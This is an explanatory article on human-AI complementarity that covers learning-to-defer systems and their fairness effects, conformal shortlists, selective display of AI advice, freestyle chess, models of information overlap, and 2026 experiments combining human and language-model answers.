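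Suppose a scan has a 60% chance of showing cancer, and the doctor is right about 85% of such scans. The loss is lowest when the model assigns a probability of 32% (0.60 / 1.85) to "cancer", 22% (0.40 / 1.85) to "no cancer" and 46% (0.85 / 1.85) to "defer". "Defer" has the highest probability, so the doctor decides.

Training the two tasks together also lets the program specialise. If the doctor is excellent with one type of patient, the program can learn less about that type and more about the others. This helps most when data are scarce. With 2,000 training images and a simulated expert, Mozannar and Sontag's system was right 70% of the time, compared with 62% for a system that estimated the program's and the expert's confidence separately.

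In one of their tests, which involved sorting small photographs into ten categories, the team was more accurate than either member alone. The researchers simulated an average person by drawing at random from real people's answers. The simulated person was right 95.2% of the time, the benchmark network 90.5% and the deferral system 96.3%. The system classified about half of the images itself and was right on 99.2% of those.

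Madras and colleagues also report deferral systems that beat both members, but their evidence is weaker because the "people" were other programs with extra information. In the test on criminal defendants, that information was whether the defendant later reoffended violently, which no judge could know in advance and which is part of the outcome to be predicted. The test shows that the program can learn whom to rely on, but gives little indication of how much a real judge would add.

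### What a deferral program cannot know

*Who Should Predict?* (2023) points out that a deferral program chooses who decides before the person has looked at the case, and without access to information that only the person has. If a patient takes blood thinners but their record looks routine, the program will decide the case and the doctor will never learn about the drug. With advice or the confirmation tree, a person at least sees every case.

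Staff time is another constraint. A clinic may be able to review only 20% of its scans, so the program has to choose the scans for which the doctor's advantage is greatest. In *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, Charusaie and Samadi (2024) prove that the best fixed rule under such a limit can be too hard to compute. The problem becomes manageable if the program may choose at random in some borderline cases. Research cited in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) extends deferral to settings with several experts, with experts who vary over time, and with limits on each expert's workload.

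### Two fair deciders, one unfair system

Deferral can create a gap between groups even if neither the program nor the person treats them unequally. Charusaie and Samadi give an example with four people, all of whom deserve a favourable decision:

| Person | Group | Program | Human | Best deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | yes | no | yes (program decides) |
| 2 | A | no | yes | yes (human decides) |
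| 3 | B | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | B | no | no | no |

The program and the human each approve half of each group. The best deferral system approves everyone in group A but still only half of group B. Every system here that is more accurate than either member produces unequal results. The gap appears because the program and the human make different mistakes about group A but the same mistakes about group B, so only group A gains from having both, though nobody in group B is worse off than before.

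A combined system can be much less fair than either the human or the model alone. Mozannar and Sontag tested systems that gave each tweet to either a program or a simulated reviewer to check for offensive language. They measured how much more often harmless tweets were flagged if they were in African-American English. The gap was 23 percentage points for the program and 3 for the reviewer, but 45 for a system that deferred to whichever was more confident. With a reviewer who made more mistakes on tweets that were not in African-American English, the system's gap was 15 points. Mozannar and Sontag's own training method did not significantly reduce these gaps.

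A program that hands uncertain cases to a human can also affect groups unequally. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that letting a model skip uncertain cases usually raises its average accuracy but can widen the accuracy gap between groups. This is less of a problem if the model was equally accurate for all groups to begin with. A group whose cases often go to a human may also wait longer for a decision or get closer attention, and accuracy figures don't measure either effect.

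Designers can require the system to keep the gap between groups below a limit. Charusaie and Samadi work out the best rule under such a requirement. When the goal is equal shares of favourable decisions, the rule subtracts a small penalty from the value of each favourable decision in the group with the larger share and adds a bonus in the other group.

Suppose the penalty and the bonus are both 0.10, and a defendant has a 70% chance of deserving release. The judge would be right about such defendants 68% of the time and would release half of them. Without the requirement, the program decides, because 0.70 is more than 0.68. With the requirement, releasing a defendant in the group that is ahead is worth 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60. Deferring is worth 0.68 − 0.05 = 0.63, because the penalty applies only if the judge releases the defendant, which happens half the time. The case therefore goes to the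 judge. In the other group, the bonus makes releasing worth 0.80 and deferring worth 0.73, so the program decides.

Two defendants with the same record therefore get different decision-makers because they belong to different groups. A court might find that hard to defend, even though it narrows the gap. On 1,000 defendants with real human predictions, the method achieved smaller racial gaps than two earlier methods. It was not necessarily more accurate when the researchers allowed larger gaps.

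### Letting people choose from a shortlist

The shortlists that Straitouri and colleagues study rely on *conformal prediction*, a family of statistical techniques. In a simple version, a program records the probability that the model gave to the right answer in each past case. It then finds a cutoff that 90% of these probabilities exceed. For a new case, it lists every answer whose probability is above the cutoff. If new cases resemble the old ones, about 90% of the lists will contain the right answer.

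The person has to choose from the list, so the team can't be right more often than the list contains the correct answer. A list with only the model's top answer amounts to full automation, and a list with every answer leaves the person to decide alone. An organisation that could test every kind of list would therefore find one that makes the team at least as good as the model or the person alone. The team beats both only if lists of intermediate length suit the person's abilities.

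The most likely answers don't always make the best list. Suppose a model gives a patient a 50% chance of having disease A, 30% for B and 20% for C. The doctor can always tell C from the other two, but can't tell A from B and picks between them at random.

| Shortlist | Chance that the doctor is right |
|---|---|
| A | 50% |
| A, B | 40% |
| A, B, C | 60% |
| A, C | 70% |

The best list leaves out the second most likely disease, because it would only confuse the doctor. No cutoff on the model's probabilities can produce this list.

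With 16 possible answers, there are 65,535 possible lists for each case, and the value of each depends on how people would choose from it. De Toni and colleagues showed in 2024 that finding the best lists is computationally hard, and Campagner and colleagues describe the general problem as infeasible. Designers can still use lists that are good enough, but they need an accurate model and data on which answers people confuse.

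### Showing advice only where it helps

The fact-checking study by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky treats advice as one option among several. For each level of the AI's confidence, an organisation can automate the decision, show the AI's prediction to a person, or let the person decide without it. An invented example shows how this could work:

| AI's confidence | Share of cases | AI alone | Person alone | Person with advice | Best option |
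|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 97% | 80% | 90% | automate |
| Medium | 30% | 82% | 78% | 86% | show advice |
| Low | 20% | 60% | 75% | 70% | hide advice |

Using the best option in each row gives an overall accuracy of 89.3%, compared with 85.1% for the AI alone, 84.8% for people who always see its advice and 78.4% for people alone. The bottom row resembles Agarwal and Moehring's experiment, in which radiologists did worse with advice when the AI was unsure.

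Amin and colleagues explain that Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky's method assumes that a person's chance of being right depends only on how probable the AI's message makes each answer. The method doesn't need a theory of how people think about advice. If the assumption holds, researchers can predict the effect of messages they haven't tested. For example, a single label of "probably true" for cases whose probabilities average 75% should have the same effect as displaying 75%.

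The assumption usually fails when the person and the AI rely on some of the same evidence. In the earlier pneumonia example, the AI's risk figure gives the doctor little new information if it is based on the shadow, but a great deal if it is based on the texture. Amin and colleagues show that correlation neglect can make an informative prediction harmful, so that hiding it is better. If an organisation's staff and software share much of their evidence, it would therefore need to test each way of showing the advice on its own staff, because results from one display may not predict the effect of another.

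## What happens to the human contribution as models get stronger?

People tend to have less to add as models improve, but how fast this happens depends on what they know that a model doesn't and on how well they use its advice. In chess, human-computer pairs competed well against the best computers for some years and then lost their advantage. A mathematical model predicts that human-AI teams in other fields will also lose their advantage if people never learn to use AI better. In experiments with recent language models, people still get many questions right that the models get wrong, but researchers haven't found a reliable way to identify those questions in advance.

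### Chess

In 1998 Garry Kasparov introduced a form of chess in which each player could consult a computer during the game. From 2005 to 2008, players in eight online "freestyle" tournaments could use any help they liked. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Stephen Zackery, won the first, although grandmasters with computers had also entered.

The human-computer pairs in freestyle chess tournaments were at least close to the best computers of their day, but their superiority is less certain than the tournaments' reputation suggests. An entry running on the supercomputer Hydra won the second tournament, so Ozymandias (2019), writing on a forum for this kind of chess, goes too far in claiming that the tournaments made computers playing alone obsolete overnight. Better evidence comes from *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, which used Stockfish 4, a chess program from 2013, to grade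 850 performances from the eight tournaments and 849 by computers alone in the same years. Freestyle entries took 85 of the top 100 places for choosing the same moves as Stockfish, but slightly less than their share of the top places for making the smallest errors. Error size is probably a better guide to who would win, since a move that differs from Stockfish's may be almost as good. However, many of the computers had the advantage of more thinking time.

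This period has no exact end date. By 2013 the economist Tyler Cowen and others found it hard to see a major advantage for human-computer pairs over computers alone. In a 2017 freestyle chess tournament, a program playing alone came first and the best human-computer entry came third. One tournament isn't conclusive, and Kasparov said that same year that a pair with the right operator could still beat the top computers. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess*, an article promoting a database of games, says that people still contribute to opening research in correspondence chess.

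According to the same article, even the best human could no longer really compete with a computer after about 2005. Human-computer pairs were still doing well in 2008, so people remained useful for some time after computers had overtaken them. They could choose between moves that a program rated equally, or notice a long-term plan that it undervalued. As programs improved, people had fewer mistakes to correct but could still overrule good moves. Once a program is at least as good as the human in every type of position, Donahue and colleagues' result rules out complementarity.

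Chess is a poor guide to how long the contribution of doctors or hotline workers will last, because they often have information about a case that the model lacks. A chess player and a program both see the whole board.

### When AI starts to help, and when it does better alone

Amin and colleagues model how the human contribution changes as AI improves. In their terms, the value of a piece of information is how much it would lower a decision-maker's average loss if that person used it perfectly. The *marginal value* of an AI's advice is how much it would lower the loss of someone who already has their own information. People don't use advice perfectly, so for squared error and some other common losses,

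gain over the human alone = marginal value of the advice − penalty for misusing it.

Advice that is nearly worthless alone can be very useful when combined with other evidence. Suppose a disease affects 1 in 1,000 people. A doctor and an AI, working from different evidence, each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from one of them means only a 6.5% chance of disease, which may be too low to justify a risky treatment. Flags from both mean an 83% chance. But if an AI detects the same things in an X-ray as an expert does, the expert learns almost nothing new from it, even though it may be very accurate. A model that scores better on tests therefore doesn't help its users more if it has improved only at what they already know.

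Amin and colleagues model the evidence about a case as a large pool of equally useful clues, some held by the person and some by the AI. *Information overlap*, written λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person knows how reliable each source is but, like the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study, shows correlation neglect and so double-counts any clue that both have.

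Write τ₀ for the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, and τ_H and τ_A for the precision that the person's and the AI's clues add. Precision is one divided by the variance, so it grows in proportion to the number of clues. If S = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A and the loss is squared error, the average losses are

- human alone: H = 1 / (τ₀ + τ_H)
- AI alone: A = 1 / (τ₀ + τ_A)
- team: T = 1/S + 2λτ_A / S².

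The person believes that the team's loss is only 1/S. The second term is what the overlap adds to it.

In the next table, τ₀ and τ_H are both 1 and the overlap is 60%. An AI strength of 1 therefore means the AI has as many clues as the person.

| AI's strength (τ_A) | Human alone | AI alone | Team that double-counts | Team that uses the advice perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | 0.492 |
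| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.444 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.397 |

In the first row, the advice has a marginal value of 0.008, but the penalty for double-counting is 0.013, so the person would do better without the advice. In the second row, the marginal value is 0.056 and the penalty is 0.022, and the team does better than either the human or the AI alone. In the third row, the team still does better than the human alone but worse than the AI alone.

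The AI starts to help the person when

τ_A > (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1).

If the overlap is below one half, the right side is negative, so even a weak AI helps. The AI does better than the team when

τ_A > [τ_H − 2λτ₀ + √((τ_H − 2λτ₀)² + 8λτ_H(τ₀ + τ_H))] / 4λ.

The team can beat both members only if the AI reaches the helping threshold before it reaches the other one. This requires an overlap below ½ + τ_H / (2(τ₀ + τ_H)), which is 75% for the values in the table. The result is a different sequence for each level of overlap:

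| Overlap | AI starts to help the human at | AI alone is best from | Best decision-maker as AI improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | any strength | 2.56 | team, then AI |
| 60% | 0.40 | 1.21 | human, then team, then AI |
| 85% | too late to matter | 1.00 | human, then AI |

With 85% overlap, cooperation is never the best option, because advice would help the person only at an AI strength of 1.4, and the AI alone already beats the person above a strength of 1.

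### Why automation wins in the model

Every sequence in the table ends with the AI deciding alone, and Amin and colleagues call this inevitable as AI improves. But that conclusion assumes people keep double-counting. Someone who used the advice perfectly would never do worse than the AI, because they could adopt its answer whenever they had nothing to add (first table, last column). The model therefore predicts what happens if AI improves but people don't get better at using its advice.

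People might learn to double-count less. An interface could show which parts of the AI's advice are new to the user, and users could get feedback on cases where they misjudged the advice. If they double-counted less, an AI would have to be stronger before it did better alone than with them. In a study by Holstein and colleagues, participants mostly worked out what a model was missing after practising on 12 houses, though that task was much easier than medicine. If a new model arrives every few months, what users learned from working with earlier ones could also go out of date.

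This route to automation differs from the "dominance trap", in which people come to rely too much on a strong AI. In Amin and colleagues' model, even diligent people can do harm, because they don't know which of the AI's evidence they have already used.

The exact thresholds shouldn't be taken as forecasts. The model assumes that people give the AI's evidence full weight, whereas the radiologists gave it about a quarter. Such low weight would limit the harm from a weak AI but leave the team further behind a strong one. Amin and colleagues also assume that the overlap stays about the same across model generations, because a better model draws more clues from the same accessible pool. The overlap could instead rise if new models mainly learn what those experts have written down, and new sensors or records could raise or lower it.

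### Using an AI of unknown quality

Even someone who avoids double-counting has a problem when nobody knows how good a new model is at their task. Byun and Wilder ask when such a person can be certain to gain from the model's forecasts. The person knows how their own forecasts relate to the truth and can easily compare them with the model's, but doesn't know how closely the model's forecasts follow the truth. For example, a scientist can ask a model to predict the results of a thousand experiments but can't afford to run them all.

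For forecasts scored by squared error, a rule that uses the AI can be guaranteed to beat the human alone if and only if

γ < δ × (share of the variance in the human's signal that is noise).

Here δ is the lowest covariance between the AI's signal and the truth that the person considers possible, and γ is the highest covariance between the human's and the AI's errors. If δ is 0.3 and half of the variance in the human's signal is noise, γ must be below 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15.

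The largest guaranteed improvement is the square of the difference between the two sides, divided by the variance of the AI's signal. If that variance is 1 and γ is 0.05, the improvement is 0.10² = 0.01. If γ is −0.05, meaning the AI tends to err in the opposite direction from the human, the improvement is 0.20² = 0.04. An AI that makes different mistakes from the human can therefore be much safer to use than an equally accurate one that shares the human's mistakes.

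A stronger model can satisfy the condition by raising δ, even if it shares many of the human's errors. But the guarantee only compares the team with the human alone, so a strong enough AI might do better without the human. Byun and Wilder call improving on the human alone "complementarity", although the usual term is "augmentation". They describe meeting the condition with a weak human and a strong AI as a move towards automation.

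They then measured how human errors correlate with those of OpenAI's language models GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. The correlation was 0.96 for 7,383 human forecasts from ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, and 0.22 for predicted results of 43 social science surveys. Both correlations are positive, which makes a guaranteed gain harder to get.

The 0.96 figure warrants caution because the human and model forecasts share a large systematic fault, which would make their errors strongly correlated even if the forecasters knew quite different things. The average squared error was 0.514 for the human forecasts and 0.451 for the model's, while always answering 50% to yes-or-no questions would give 0.25. Rescaling the human forecasts reduced their error to 0.154. The survey result is more informative about how people and models differ.

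Byun and Wilder also tried instructions meant to make the models' errors less like people's, such as telling the model to predict and correct likely human mistakes. Most had little effect, and some raised the correlation. Asking the model to reason against the expected view had the largest effect, lowering the correlation to 0.50 for the forecasts and to −0.34 for the surveys, the only time it became negative.

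In that case, the model's own error rose from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but the error of its predictions combined with the human ones fell from 0.0051 under the ordinary instructions to 0.0049. The rescaled human predictions alone had an error of 0.0052. The gain is small, but it shows that a less accurate model can add more to human predictions.

### Two experiments on combining answers

Two experiments from 2026 tested how much people can still add to language models across many kinds of task. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used 1,886 items, including science questions, long reading passages, fact-finding and conversations in which an AI might be acting deceptively. Online participants and GPT-5-mini answered separately. The researchers dropped 300 items on which the model was almost always right, used part of the rest to set rules for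 choosing between the answers, and tested those rules on 952 items.

The model was right on 68.9% of these items, and the majority answer of three people on 49.9%. The best rule reached 69.3%. That gain of 0.4 percentage points is about four more correct answers, and Xu and colleagues say their study was too small to detect an effect of that size reliably. People had little to contribute, since they were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items. The rules also used the model's answer at least 93% of the time, because the model's confidence was a poor guide to its mistakes and, on the deception tasks, was no better than chance at identifying them.

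*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study, with 3,957 items on judging AI behaviour, facts and reasoning, 3,163 of them for testing. The table compares the results for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with those for groups of three people who answered without help.

| Who decides | Correct on the 3,163 test items |
|---|---|
| People (most common of three answers) | 64.6% |
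| Sonnet | 67.0% |
| Best rule for choosing between their answers | 68.0% |
| Ideal chooser | 79.1% |

An ideal chooser would be right whenever either the people or Sonnet is right. The best rule for choosing between them closed only about a twelfth of the gap between Sonnet and this ideal. Even that may be an overestimate, because the researchers compared several rules on the same test items. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of human answer, the best rule for each did 0.3 points worse on average than the better of the two sources alone.

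People complemented Sonnet better than a second model did. Google's Gemini 3 Flash was about as accurate as the people, but it more often failed on the same items as Sonnet. An ideal chooser between the two models would therefore have been right 74.9% of the time, less often than one choosing between Sonnet and people. In some tasks, people also had a clear advantage over Sonnet. For example, they correctly rejected 48 unsafe instructions for a household robot that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet rejected only 2 that people accepted.

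Giving all the robot tasks to people would have corrected a net total of about 33 errors and raised Sonnet's overall accuracy to 68.0%, matching the best rule's accuracy. This choice benefits from hindsight, but it suggests that knowing which kinds of task people are good at can be as useful as measuring confidence on each item.

### How much of the gap is real?

The 12-point gap overstates what people know. In one dataset, participants judged which of two AI assistant replies a user had preferred. Sonnet was right 53.4% of the time and people 46.1%. An ideal chooser, who picks the correct answer whenever either has it, would have reached 70.4%. A coin flip would be right on about half of the items Sonnet got wrong, so an ideal chooser between Sonnet and a coin would reach about 76.7%. A large gap can therefore come from lucky guesses, which no rule could identify in advance.

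Some of the human advantage may also be easy to remove. In a quiz about different cultures, participants marked each of four statements as true or false. Almost every question had exactly one true statement, but the models sometimes marked several as true. When Sonnet marked several, people were right in 96 of the 119 disagreements where one side was right. When Sonnet marked only one, it was right in 133 of 153 such disagreements. Telling the models to mark only one statement as true might fix many of these errors without a human.

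Shi and colleagues kept only datasets on which a test model scored below 70%, and they rejected several because models were already right about 96% of the time. This is sensible for studying how to combine answers, since a perfect model leaves nothing to correct, but the results don't measure how often people could correct a model in ordinary work. If researchers repeat the selection with each new generation of models, people may still appear useful on the remaining tasks while the number of those tasks shrinks.

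Help from AI made people's mistakes more like the model's. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, groups without help were right 36.7% of the time, while groups that saw three possible answers from Sonnet were right 20.6% of the time. Overall accuracy was nearly the same, at 62.5% without help and 61.7% with it, because the groups with help did better on questions that Sonnet got right. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another answer on the list was right, people rarely chose the right one. In the deception-detection tasks, only 11% of those who picked a listed answer in these cases picked the right one.

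The researchers can't confirm from their records that they assigned participants to these conditions at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Xu and colleagues found a related pattern when they showed people two possible answers from GPT-5-mini. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on items the model got right but by only 5.3 points on items it got wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. An organisation that measures only average accuracy could therefore fail to notice that it is losing the corrections it kept people involved to make.

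### What could keep people useful?

Information that never reaches the AI can preserve a human contribution even if people keep double-counting, because in Amin and colleagues' model an AI can't have more clues than its accessible pool contains.

Suppose a doctor has 100 clues about a patient's condition, and 50 of them are among the 200 clues in the hospital's records, an overlap of 25% of the records. With the values used in the tables above, the AI would need 256 clues to do better than the team, but it can get only the 200 in the records. Even with all of them, its loss is 0.333, compared with 0.313 for the team. Automation is therefore not inevitable here, however good the AI becomes at reading the records.

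If the hospital records the doctor's other 50 clues, the AI's pool grows to 250 and the overlap to 40%. The AI then needs only 171 clues to do better than the team. With all 250, its loss is 0.286, while the team's is 0.321. The doctor's observations are still valuable, but the patient would be better off if the doctor wrote them down and let the AI decide. A person can remain necessary for gathering information after they have stopped improving the final judgement.

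Developers could also train models to supply what people lack. Amin and colleagues suggest training an AI to predict the part of the outcome that human information leaves unexplained, which would reduce the overlap between what the AI and the person contribute. Byun and Wilder also want training to reward complementary information, because instructions alone did not reliably change the errors. In Hemmer and colleagues' image experiment, people gained more from an AI trained on pictures they found difficult, which gives this approach some support.

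However, both that specialised AI and the contrarian survey forecasts were less accurate alone. A company would have to choose between buying the most accurate model and buying the best partner for its staff. The best partner for one group may be a poor partner for a group with different knowledge. As general models improve, a specialised model has to add more to justify its lower accuracy, especially if the company could let the general model decide alone.

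Changing what people see may be easier than retraining a model. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw the evidence it had found but not its verdict. Because people then reach their own conclusion, they may keep more of the corrections that disappeared when they saw Sonnet's answers. Showing only the evidence would also have to work on questions where the model is confident and wrong, because a rule based on confidence would never send those to a person.
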